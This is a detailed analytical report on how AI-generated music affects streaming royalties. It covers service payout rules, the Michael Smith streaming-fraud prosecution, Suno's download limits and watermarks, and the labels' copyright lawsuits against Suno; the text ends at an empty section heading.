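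YouTube has acknowledged that AI tracks take money from musicians. Waleed Diab, who runs its business with record companies, told the Financial Times that a "huge influx" of low-effort music was "pulling market share and money away from human artists". Diab also said that the financial effect on artists so far was not significant and declined to say how much AI music YouTube had, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*. Both statements can be true, because even a small percentage of YouTube's music payments is a lot of money. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. Half a percent of that would be $40 million, although YouTube hasn't said that AI tracks received that much.

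AI music's share of listening could also grow. In November 2025, Deezer put AI tracks at about 0.5% of its streams and estimated that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, which left 0.15% as genuine listening. Its current figures put genuine listening between 0.15% and 0.45%. The genuine share may therefore have stayed the same or tripled in about a year, but Deezer's range is too wide to tell which. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) describes platforms as betting that the low share on Apple Music may not last.

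There is some evidence of real demand for AI music. A Duke University paper, *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), notes that human artists often need six months to a year to see results on Spotify. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music was made with AI, had more than a million monthly listeners there within weeks of its first release. Xania Monet, the poet's project that uses Suno, reached the Billboard charts and signed a multimillion-dollar contract with Hallwood Media, according to Michigan Public.

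Background music is probably where AI tracks can replace human ones most easily. Someone who plays a piano playlist to fall asleep may never learn who recorded it and has little reason to notice a substitution. If such music accounts for 5% of a service's counted streams, and the 0.46% taken by AI tracks comes entirely from that share, the musicians who make it would lose about 9% of their royalties, while a rock band on the same service would lose nothing. No service has published figures that would show whether this has happened, so the 9% only illustrates how some musicians could lose much more than the average.

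Even perfect detection wouldn't catch listening that moves from streaming services to Suno itself. The Suno investor C.C. Gong said most of her listening had moved there. If enough people like her cancelled their subscriptions, artists could easily lose more than the 0.46% calculated from Deezer's figures. For example, a service that lost 1% of its subscription revenue would have about 1% less to pay every artist.

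So far this looks like a future risk. Suno had 2 million subscribers in February, when Spotify had about 290 million. If every Suno subscriber had cancelled Spotify, Spotify would have lost less than 1% of its subscribers. Many Suno subscribers are hobbyists who presumably still want to hear their favourite bands. Universal's subscription growth also sped up in the third quarter, which would be unlikely if large numbers of listeners were cancelling.

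### Forecasts of lost income

The most widely quoted forecast comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. In a 2024 study with the consultancy PMP Strategy, CISAC estimated that AI would put nearly 25% of music creators' income at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion a year. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it, as Wendel did in October 2026.

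The forecast covers much more than royalty dilution. CISAC expected that by 2028 AI music would account for about 20% of streaming services' music revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for films, advertisements and online videos. The streaming figure looks much too high at present. AI tracks account for less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music, so their share would have to grow more than fortyfold in two years to reach 20%. On Deezer they account for at most 3% of streams, and most of those streams earn nothing.

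Figures from streaming services can't be used to test the part about music libraries, because a Suno track in an advertisement doesn't appear in Deezer's data. AI may cost musicians the most here, and the composers affected have income that wouldn't appear in Universal's subscription results. CISAC also represents the people who would lose money, which is a reason to check its assumptions but not to dismiss its estimate.

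No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much human musicians have lost to AI tracks. The figures from Deezer, Apple and Universal measure how much people listen to AI music, but not what they would have played otherwise, which is needed to work out which musicians lost.

Comparing musicians' income before and after Suno's arrival wouldn't show whether AI tracks lower royalties, because listening habits were already changing. Ingham cites Luminate data showing that Americans streamed less current music in 2025 than in 2024, and that older music accounted for all the growth. At Universal, older recordings rose from 54% of recorded music revenue in 2018 to 66% in 2025. A new band could easily mistake the effect of this much larger shift for that of AI.

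Tidal's ban on fully AI-generated music, due to begin on 9 December 2026, offers a better test. Researchers could follow subscribers who had been playing AI tracks and see what they play after the ban. If they turn to similar human musicians, the AI tracks were probably replacing those musicians. If they listen less, the AI tracks were mostly adding streams. Tidal would have to share its listening data, and its subscriber base may be too small for the results to apply to Spotify.

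### What listeners want and what they play

Surveys suggest that many people dislike the idea of AI music. Universal surveyed 28,000 people in 13 countries and found that 69% of music streamers were uninterested in AI artists, while 11% were interested. Music Business Worldwide reported that 76% wanted clear labels and 67% wanted to be able to filter AI music out. People who were open to AI in music were most interested in personalised playlists, restored or remixed old recordings, and reinterpretations of existing songs. Those preferences suit the walled gardens that Universal wants to license, so the company had a commercial interest in the result.

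Deezer also has a commercial interest, because it sells its detection technology, but its 2026 survey with the polling company Ipsos had mixed results. The survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries. According to Wendel, 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and 60% of streaming users didn't want it in the main charts alongside human music. But 61% of streaming users would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, and 41% wanted to filter it out, down from 45% the year before.

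The gap between Universal's 67% and Deezer's 41% may come partly from the wording, since someone can want the option of a filter without planning to use it.

Attitudes can change quickly, and they differ between countries. In the Deezer survey, only 37% of Americans considered AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 percentage points from 2025, while 61% of Brazilians agreed that it could be one. Luminate found that net interest in AI music (positive answers minus negative ones) fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. But about a third of the people Luminate surveyed didn't care either way, according to Michigan Public. That matters for royalties because indifferent listeners have no reason to skip an AI track.

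People may also be playing AI music without knowing it. In the Deezer survey, 74% of streaming users believed that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks, but about 57% of the people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one. Wendel presents this as a gap between what listeners think is in their playlists and what is there. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't measure how many people were wrong. If both figures are typical of all listeners, though, many people were wrong.

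A single AI track in a playlist of several hundred takes almost nothing from the royalty pool. The finding's more important implication is that dislike of AI music can protect musicians only if listeners know what they're hearing. In Deezer's earlier listening test, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human-made music. Labeling and filtering AI tracks could therefore reduce their streams, even if no service changed its payment rules.

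### What the services pay

Most of the large services still pay for fully AI-generated tracks in some circumstances, although the rules changed quickly in 2026. In early December they were as follows:

| Service | Does a fully AI-generated track earn royalties? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes, on streams that it considers genuine | Labels the tracks and leaves them out of recommendations |
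| Spotify | Yes, once the track passes 1,000 streams in a year | Labels AI artists and restricts recommendations |
| Apple Music | Yes, apparently on the same terms as other tracks | Requires suppliers to disclose AI use |
| YouTube | Not from subscriptions, but it can earn advertising money | Recommends low-quality AI music less often |
| Tidal | No | Bans the tracks from 9 December |

Deezer's position is more cautious than its publicity might suggest. It removes AI tracks from recommendations, partly so that they don't dilute the royalty pool "in any significant way", but it still pays royalties when a real person plays one. Wendel says that removing the tracks altogether or ending payment for them are only possible future steps that need "careful consideration". By the end of the year, Deezer plans to let users exclude AI tracks from their search results.

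*YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Spotify has said its 1,000-stream threshold helps to prevent AI tracks from earning money. A recording needs 1,000 streams over the previous 12 months before it earns anything, and Spotify divides the money it withholds among the tracks that qualify. This works well against huge numbers of tracks that hardly anyone plays, but it doesn't stop royalties from going to AI acts with an audience or to people who use bots to push each track past the threshold. It also denies payment to human musicians with small followings.

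Spotify's other measures affect how many people hear AI tracks. In August it began labelling the profiles of fully AI-generated artists as "AI Personas" and said it would leave their music out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, reported that listeners could also flag songs they believed were AI-generated. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, reported that by October Spotify was keeping 50 million tracks out of recommendations and had deleted another 75 million. Uploaders who conceal their use of AI may avoid the label, so the policy depends on how well Spotify can check artists' disclosures.

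Apple introduced optional disclosure tags in March and made them compulsory in August for music in which AI created "a material portion". It plans to show listeners a "Made With AI" label. Alston describes a disclosure rule, and Apple does not appear to have announced that tagged tracks will earn less. Apple does withhold payment for fraudulent streams, and Nash said it excluded 2 billion of them in 2025, across all kinds of music.

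YouTube went further on 4 December, when Diab announced that it was "rolling out changes" to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. Diab argued in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that subscribers' money should benefit the people who make the music. Musicians who use AI for part of a song can still earn from subscriptions. According to Constantin, YouTube identifies the excluded tracks with its own detection technology, disclosures from uploaders and digital watermarks.

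The exception for advertising is less generous to AI uploaders than it may seem. On ordinary videos, YouTube shares the money from each video's own advertisements, so an AI track reduces a musician's income only if people watch it instead of the musician's work. In a subscription pool, an AI track also reduces the income of musicians whose fans never play AI music.

*Tidal isn't banning AI music* (Chen, 2026) reported that in June Tidal stopped paying royalties for music made entirely with AI but still allowed it on the service. In November, Tidal announced that it would ban these tracks. Since they had already stopped earning royalties, the ban won't do much more to prevent dilution, though it could send some listeners back to human musicians.

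Music executives lobbied YouTube for months to remove AI tracks from its subscription payouts, and they have pressed Spotify to do the same. This seems slightly at odds with Universal's assurances to investors, because a company that loses nothing to dilution has little to gain from such a rule. The executives may expect AI listening to grow, or their companies' contracts may protect them less than Nash suggested. If Spotify agreed, independent musicians without such contracts would probably benefit most.

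## Streaming fraud and Suno's download limits

Fraudsters almost certainly use some Suno tracks, but nobody has published a figure for how many. In the text published by The Trichordist, the signatories wrote of "a serious concern" that Suno had become "a fraud-fodder factory on an industrial scale". Complete Music Update left out that qualification and reported that, according to the signatories, Suno had become one. Court papers from a US prosecution show why a fraudster would want a music generator, but the evidence that Suno in particular supplies fraudsters is much weaker.

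### How Michael Smith's scheme worked

Michael Smith, a musician in Cornelius, North Carolina, made millions of dollars from songs that hardly anyone listened to. US Department of Justice prosecutors described his method in the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). He bought thousands of email addresses, paid people to register streaming accounts with them, and used software to play his own songs on those accounts continuously. He chose family plans, which cost less per account, and paid with debit cards in false names. Virtual private networks hid that all the accounts were operating from his home.

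In October 2017 Smith estimated that his 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, he would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

He also needed many songs. If his bots had played only one, it would have received 241 million streams in a year, an enormous number for an unknown artist. Spread over 10,000 songs, the same streams come to about 66 a day each. In October 2018 Smith told two partners that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", and the following May he complained that a song "comes down" if it gets too many.

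If a fraudster spread a billion streams over tens of thousands of songs, each song would have more than 10,000 plays, not "a couple", as the prosecutors wrote. That is still a modest total for a song over several years. Such a scheme could still work under Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold, since Smith's 241 million streams would have been enough for 241,000 tracks to reach it.

Smith first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company. In a February 2019 contract, the company agreed to provide 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. The executive told Smith that the product was "not 'music,'" but "'instant music'". The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names, so Smith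 gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Knuckles".

By June 2019 the AI songs had been streamed 88 million times and were earning about $110,000 a month. Smith asked for another 10,000 songs so he could spread the plays more widely. In one month of 2023 his bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, four times his 2017 estimate.

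There is no sign that Suno was involved. Smith signed his contract with the AI company three years before Shulman co-founded Suno, and the indictment describes no other AI supplier. The case shows how useful a music generator can be to a fraudster, but it is not evidence that fraudsters use Suno.

### The plea and the sentence

Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The charge carried a maximum of five years in prison. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department calls the case its first criminal prosecution over AI-assisted streaming fraud.

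Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith's lawyers argued he should avoid prison, partly because the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. But the royalties came from pools that Smith's bots had diluted, so other rights holders did lose the money, though the loss was spread so widely that few musicians could have noticed it.

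A fraudster can manage with far fewer tracks. In 2024, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months in prison for using bots to play 689 tracks, and an appeal court later raised the sentence to 24 months after finding more extensive fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Streaming fraud doesn't require a music generator, but a generator makes it much easier to run a scheme as large as Smith's without attracting attention to any one song.

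### What Deezer's 85% measures

The signatories' main evidence about fraud is a figure from Deezer. In January 2026, Deezer (2026) announced that it had detected fraud in "up to 85% of all streams on AI-generated music". MusicRadar reported that 85% of the AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, but Deezer's figure measures streams and doesn't support a claim about tracks.

Deezer hasn't published the share of its AI tracks that have fake plays, and that share can't be worked out from the percentage of streams that are fraudulent. Suppose a service has 1,000 AI tracks. In total, bots play ten of them 850 times and people play the others 150 times. Then 85% of the streams are fraudulent, but only 1% of the tracks have fake plays.

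This figure also does not establish Wendel's claim that fraud is evidently the primary purpose of uploading these tracks. Deezer would need to know how many uploaders are buying or producing fake plays. A few people with thousands of bots could account for most of the fraudulent streams, while a much larger number of hobbyists upload songs that nobody plays.

The fraudulent share in 2025 varied "depending on the month", according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*, so "up to" 85% appears to refer to the worst month rather than the average for the year.

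Even so, fraud is far more common among streams of AI tracks than among streams of other music. Music Business Worldwide reported that 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. AI tracks make up 1–3% of Deezer's streams. If 85% of those are fake, fraudulent AI streams make up 0.85–2.55% of all streams, and about 6–7% of other streams are fraudulent.

The same calculation weakens the case for treating Suno as the main source of fraud. On these figures, tracks that Deezer classifies as fully AI-generated account for between a tenth and a third of the fraudulent streams on its platform. Their share of fraud for 2025 as a whole may have been lower, since Deezer put AI tracks at only about 0.5% of its streams that November. If Suno had closed at the end of 2025, most of the fraud on Deezer would probably have continued.

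None of these figures is specific to Suno. The most direct test of the signatories' accusation would be a fraud rate for each generator, which Deezer could calculate.

### Apple's and Spotify's figures

The signatories rely on JP Morgan's analysts to apply Deezer's figure to other services, but the letter doesn't show whether the analysts meant fraud or only the number of AI tracks the services receive. Complete Music Update says Deezer and Spotify get largely the same deliveries from the same distributors. Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal's Michael Nash also called Deezer "representative" when he cited the 85% figure to investors.

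Streaming services receive many of the same deliveries, so they probably have similar numbers of AI tracks. Their fraud rates are less likely to be similar, because fraudsters choose where to send their bots and each service has its own methods of catching them.

Apple's overall figure for fraud is much lower than Deezer's 8%. Apple Music refused to pay for as many as 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025, which made up less than 0.5% of all listening, according to RouteNote's *Apple Music two billion fraudulent streams in 2025* (2026). Apple Music has no free tier, which may make bot accounts more expensive to run there. Apple may also catch less of the fraud, or the two companies may define it differently.

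Apple's total of fraudulent streams covers human music as well as AI music, as Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* points out, so it doesn't show whether most AI streams were fake or hardly any were.

Spotify deleted more than 75 million spam tracks over 12 months, according to *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), an article from the US law firm Venable. That is about 205,000 a day, nearly twice the daily number of new tracks Luminate counted in 2025, so Spotify was probably removing many older uploads as well. The total doesn't show how many fake plays the deleted tracks had, so it can't confirm or contradict Deezer's 85% either.

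### Fines for fake streams

Apple also fines people for fraud, and in 2026 it doubled the penalties to between 10% and 50% of the royalties that the fake streams would have earned. Music 3.0's *Apple Music Has Good And Bad News About AI Music* (2026) quotes Apple's claim that the penalties have reduced fraud by 60% over time. Apple withholds the royalties as well, so a fraudster it catches earns nothing and owes the fine, contrary to the article's argument that someone who tries to take $1 million and pays a $500,000 fine still makes money.

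The fine matters because no service catches every fake stream. Without one, a fraudster can profit from whatever gets through. With one, fraud stops paying once the service catches a large enough share of the fake streams, even if the bots cost nothing to run:

share the service must catch = 1 ÷ (1 + fine as a fraction of royalties)

At the old maximum fine of 25%, Apple would have had to catch 80% of fake streams to make fraud unprofitable. At the new maximum of 50%, it needs to catch about 67%. In practice the necessary share is lower because fraudsters have to pay for accounts and tracks. These figures also assume that Apple can collect the fine.

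### Limits on downloads

Since 3 September 2026, Suno has limited how many songs its users can download. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) allows free users seven downloads in total, Pro subscribers 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60 a month. Free downloads are for personal use only. Subscribers can buy more downloads, and Premier subscribers have no limit when they work in Suno Studio, the company's production software. The limits also apply to songs that users made before September.

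Suno agreed to limits before the signatories wrote their letter. When it settled with Warner in November 2025, the companies announced that paying users would have monthly download caps and could pay for more, according to Music Business Worldwide. They also said that free users wouldn't be able to download songs at all, so the seven downloads are a small concession to those users. Suno now says the limits are meant to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". That is close to the signatories' complaint, but there is no evidence that the campaign changed the policy.

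The limits make bulk exporting much more expensive. Before they took effect, subscribers could download every song that their plan let them make.

| Plan | Monthly price | Most songs a subscriber could export before | Most now, without extras or Studio | Cost per song before | Cost per song now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $8–$10 | 500 | 20 | 1.6–2 cents | 40–50 cents |
| Premier | $24–$30 | 2,000 | 60 | 1.2–1.5 cents | 40–50 cents |

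The cost per exported song has risen 25-fold on Pro and 33-fold on Premier for someone who used the whole allowance. Nothing has changed for someone who releases an album a year, and Shulman was probably right to write that the policy wouldn't affect "the vast majority" of users.

Suno's subscribers can still export a very large number of songs in total. If all 2 million were on Pro and used every download, they could export 40 million songs a month. Deezer receives about 2.7 million fully AI-generated tracks a month from all generators, a number Suno's subscribers could match with fewer than two downloads each. Because the limits apply to each account, they should affect people who upload thousands of songs much more than they affect dilution by millions of people who upload a few.

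### Would the limits have stopped Smith?

Smith's payments offer a way to judge whether 50 cents a song is enough to deter a fraudster. In June 2019, when he asked for 10,000 more songs, he was paying the AI company's chief executive 10% of about $110,000 a month, or about $11,000. Before September 2026, five Premier accounts could have produced 10,000 songs in a month for $150 at most. The same number would now require 167 accounts and cost about $5,000, which is still less than half of what Smith was paying.

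Price alone would therefore not have stopped Smith. Opening 167 accounts would be more trouble than opening five and would give Suno more chances to notice, but he at times ran as many as 10,000 bot accounts on streaming services. The limits are a better deterrent to small operators whose songs earn only a few cents each.

Fraudsters may also have cheaper ways around the limits. Suno didn't explain in its announcement what prevents a Premier subscriber from passing ordinary songs through Suno Studio and downloading them without limit. If nothing does, 2,000 songs a month may still cost as little as 1.5 cents each, though passing them through Studio would take extra work. Users can also record a song as it plays. Suno's new terms forbid this, but people who already lie to Spotify are unlikely to comply.

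Suno announced the limits on 10 August, more than three weeks before they took effect. Anyone who planned to upload tracks in bulk had time to download a large stock first, which could delay any fall in uploads for months.

### Watermarks and the EU's marking rule

A watermark is a signal in the audio that software can read but listeners can't hear. Besides marking permitted downloads, Suno can now mark which plan a song came from, and its terms forbid users from removing these marks to hide a song's origin. Shulman has promised that Suno will work with distribution platforms on fraud, so a distributor could eventually refuse a Suno song that was made on the free plan or recorded instead of downloaded.

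The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Services already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Suno does not appear to have said publicly how it meets this requirement, and the deadline passed too recently for any effect to show in streaming data.

Watermarks identify AI tracks but not fake plays, since bots can also stream human recordings and real people can listen to watermarked songs. The marks will help most where a service or distributor already has a rule about AI music, such as YouTube's exclusion of fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. They could also help investigators trace the source of a fraudster's tracks. Songs downloaded before Suno introduced the new marks won't carry them.

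### Uploads and fraud since September

No published figure shows that uploads or fraud have fallen since the limits began. Deezer's October upload count probably covers the summer, and the fraud rate Wendel gave with it was for 2025.

Because v6 came out in the same month as the limits, a lower total would be hard to interpret. Separate counts for each generator, with the share of streams that were fraudulent, would be more useful. If the limits were working, fraudulent streams of Suno tracks should fall faster than those of other generators' tracks. Fraud on other generators' tracks should rise if fraudsters had switched to them.

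### Who could stop the fraud

A distributor warned Smith about suspicious plays in March 2018, and that October told him it planned to remove his music from every service. In March 2019, a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he had committed fraud. Smith denied everything each time. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects certain streaming royalties for songwriters in the United States, stopped paying him in 2023, but his scheme continued until 2024.

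Each of these companies could see part of what he was doing. A streaming service has the best evidence of fake plays, because it can see accounts playing music all day. A distributor can see one customer delivering thousands of songs under invented names, and a generator can see one account downloading far more songs than anybody could edit or promote. Streaming services should have the main responsibility for detecting the fraud, since neither of the others can see who is listening.

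But services don't have a strong financial reason to do this. When the royalty pool is a fixed share of revenue, bots change who receives the money but not how much the service pays out. The service may even collect subscription fees from the bot accounts. According to the indictment, Smith moved $1.3 million of his royalties into debit card accounts to pay for his streaming subscriptions and promote the scheme. A distributor that takes a percentage of its customers' earnings also makes more money when a customer's fraud succeeds, unless a service fines the distributor or takes the money back.

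Unlike the AI company's chief executive in Smith's case, who allegedly took a share of the proceeds, Suno earns money from subscriptions, and there is no public evidence that it knowingly supplied a fraudster. But it sold plans with commercial rights and up to 2,000 downloadable songs a month, and it waited more than nine months after the Warner settlement to introduce the limits it had announced. It could have acted sooner against the small number of accounts exporting songs in bulk.

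Venable recommends that companies verify uploaders' identities and share warnings about suspected fraud, so that someone caught by one service can't easily continue on another. This might have stopped Smith years earlier. It would also make mistakes more harmful, because a musician wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all of them. Smith lied when he blamed outside promoters for his streams, but an honest musician might hire a promoter without knowing that it used bots. A shared system would need to let that musician see the evidence and appeal.

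## What the courts have said about training and dilution

No US court has decided whether Suno broke the law by training its models on other people's recordings. In the main case, which Universal and Sony are pursuing in federal court in Boston, the motions that could settle the question aren't due until June 2027. A court in Munich ruled against Suno in July 2026, but its ruling covers only six songs, and its main reason will be harder for the labels to use in Boston. The law is even less settled on dilution, the idea that a flood of competing AI works counts as harm under copyright law. Two federal judges in California disagreed about it within days of each other in June 2025.

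### What Suno trained on

Suno's lawyers no longer dispute the broad facts, but they deny that Suno's conduct was unlawful. In their answer to the labels' first complaint, they admitted that Suno's program had learned from tens of millions of recordings, presumably including some of the labels' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. In October 2026 they again admitted that Suno had taken training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program for downloading videos, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

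404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes stolen source code, supplied by a hacker, that appears to date from 2023 and 2024, and gives the size of several datasets. The two largest, labelled youtube_music and ytm_tagged, total 266,000 hours. Others came from the stock music library Pond5 (62,000 hours), a library of sheet music and classical recordings called the International Music Score Library Project (20,000), the lyrics site Genius (18,000) and Deezer (12,000). If the datasets don't overlap, they add up to about 382,000 hours, or 44 years of continuous audio.

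One file put the number of clips from YouTube Music at 2,013,545. If these clips make up the 113,879 hours in the youtube_music dataset, the average clip lasted 3 minutes 24 seconds, about the length of a complete song. At that length, all the datasets together would hold fewer than 7 million recordings. Suno has admitted to training on tens of millions, so the stolen code probably describes only part of the training data.

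Suno had claimed in court that it gathered its music while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* notes that Deezer and Pond5 both charge for access. That casts doubt on the claim but doesn't disprove it, because 404 Media couldn't tell how Suno had obtained those files. A Suno spokesperson said that the stolen code was mostly outdated and that Suno had trained its models on publicly available files on the open internet.

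The labels have better evidence than the hack provided, because the court case gave them access to Suno's training data. They searched it with audio fingerprints from Audible Magic, whose technology Suno uses to screen uploads. In May 2026 they listed 61,026 of their recordings as matches and called them "only a small fraction" of the total, according to Music Business Worldwide.

### The four fair-use factors

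Since Suno admits copying on this scale, its main defence is that the copying was fair use. A US judge decides this by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of that work the defendant used, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor settles every case. The defendant must prove fair use.

The argument about purpose mostly concerns whether training is transformative, meaning it uses the work for something new instead of replacing it. Suno's lawyers say that any copying was part of a back-end process, invisible to the public, for making a new product. They cite two 2025 rulings on language models trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had trained its models "to turn a hard corner and create something different" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge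 Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative.

The labels reply that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it copied. A language model can draft a contract or debug a program as well as write a story, whereas Suno uses recordings to generate more music. Chhabria noted in a footnote that training a model to produce works similar to those it learned from would be less transformative, according to the summary of his ruling in the Munich court's judgment, LG München I (2026). The labels can also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, under which a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original usually counts against the defendant unless the copying has another justification.

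The second factor rarely decides a case, but it favours the labels because the law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. Suno says its program only derived statistical insights from the recordings. Chhabria rejected a similar argument from Meta, because the statistical patterns in a book result from the author's creative choices. The same is true of the patterns in a song.

Suno copied whole recordings, which would normally count against it under the third factor. A judge can excuse complete copying if the new purpose requires it and the public never sees the copies. Suno plausibly needed whole recordings because short excerpts can't teach a model how a song develops over several minutes, a point nobody disputed in Munich. Chhabria accepted the copying of entire books on similar grounds.

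The labels probably have the most to gain from the fourth factor, harm to the market. In their 2024 complaint, they wrote that songs made with Suno would "compete for plays against real, copyrighted sound recordings" and dilute royalties. Suno answers that training on a large number of recordings doesn't harm any one of them.

The labels might also claim the licence fees that Suno should have paid. Suno's deals with Warner and BMG show that people will pay for such licences, which makes the loss less hypothetical than it was in 2024. However, *From Input to Impact* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) explains that Chhabria considered this argument circular. A rights holder can always say that an unpaid user should have paid, so counting the missing fee as harm would defeat every fair-use defence. If the judge in Boston agrees, the labels will need evidence of dilution or other lost sales.

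### The claim about YouTube's protection

The labels also have a claim that doesn't depend on the four factors. In September 2025 they accused Suno of getting past YouTube's rolling cipher to take "many (if not all)" of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno*. The cipher is meant to make downloading harder. Each video has a visible web address and a hidden one for the file itself, and YouTube generates the hidden address with an algorithm that it changes often.

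Section 1201(a) of the US copyright statute prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a work. Suno argued that the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). This is a serious argument because anyone can listen to a song on YouTube without bypassing such technology, and YouTube's cipher only obstructs people who want to keep the file. The labels can answer that the cipher controls access to the file, even though anyone can play the song. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a similar claim against Udio, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*, but the ruling decided only that the claim could go forward.

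How Suno obtained the recordings could also affect its fair-use defence. Alsup wrote that downloading pirated copies of books was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company immediately used them for training. Chhabria thought piracy might be evidence of bad faith but wouldn't outweigh a highly transformative purpose. Copying from YouTube is less clearly piracy than downloading from the pirate libraries in the book lawsuits, since YouTube had permission to stream most of the music that Suno took.

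### The labels' first lawsuit

The first suit, filed in June 2024, covers 560 recordings. Warner formally left the case in January 2026, two months after settling, leaving Universal and Sony as the plaintiffs.

Its deadline for motions on fair use has slipped repeatedly. In March 2026 the deadline was 8 January 2027, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. By July it was 9 April 2027. On 30 October Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV moved it again, to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Each side can use these motions to ask him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. The other side then has to respond, so a ruling before autumn 2027 is unlikely. If the two sides disagree about facts that matter, such as the likely harm to the market, he may leave the question for a jury.

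The labels tried to make the first case much larger by adding the 61,026 recordings they had found. Suno objected that this would delay a decision on fair use. On 18 August Saylor refused the request and suggested that the labels file a separate, related lawsuit, which they did a month later.

### The second lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony labels sued Suno over another 60,202 recordings. They say they named only 560 in the first complaint because Suno wouldn't reveal what it had trained on, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The new complaint also includes the rolling cipher claim.

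In *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Campbell (2026) reported that the labels also object to Suno's newest models, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. If the user data in v6's training set includes songs from the older models, the judge may have to decide whether training on the output of a model trained on copied recordings infringes those recordings. Such infringement would be harder to prove than copying from YouTube, because v6 might never have received the recordings themselves.

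The second suit greatly increases what Suno could lose. US law lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages for each work instead of proving a loss. These are normally at least $750 and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For comparison, Anthropic settled the piracy claims in *Bartz* for about $3,000 a book, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026).

| Amount per recording | First suit (560 recordings) | Second suit (60,202 recordings) |
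|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $420,000 | $45 million |
| $3,000, as in the *Bartz* settlement | $1.7 million | $181 million |
| $150,000, the maximum | $84 million | $9 billion |

The maximum would exceed Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, but a court is very unlikely to award it for every recording. Even the minimum would be a large sum, and the labels wouldn't have to show that they had lost any streams to Suno. Dilution therefore matters mainly to whether Suno is liable, not to how much it would owe. The rolling-cipher claim could add as much as $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or about $150 million if there was one for every recording in the second suit.

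Suno answered the complaint on 20 October. It claimed fair use and accused the labels of copyright misuse, saying they were trying to extend a monopoly over music. Ten days later it asked Saylor to pause the case until he decides the fair-use motions in the first one. Suno argued that the two cases involve the same facts and defences, and that a decision in the first could settle the questions about training, dilution and the cipher. Saylor had already said in August that a parallel case could be put on hold for this reason. He doesn't appear to have ruled on Suno's request.

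A pause would save both sides from arguing the same points twice. It would also postpone Suno's largest financial risk until 2027 at the earliest, giving the company more time to sign licences and replace its older models.

Apart from these two cases and the Isbell and Lowery suit over musicians' identities, Suno faces copyright claims from independent musicians, Koda in Denmark and the music library Jamendo. Jamendo wants at least €17.8 million for a dataset of about 55,600 tracks. Sony is pursuing two similar copyright cases against Udio.

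### GEMA v. Suno

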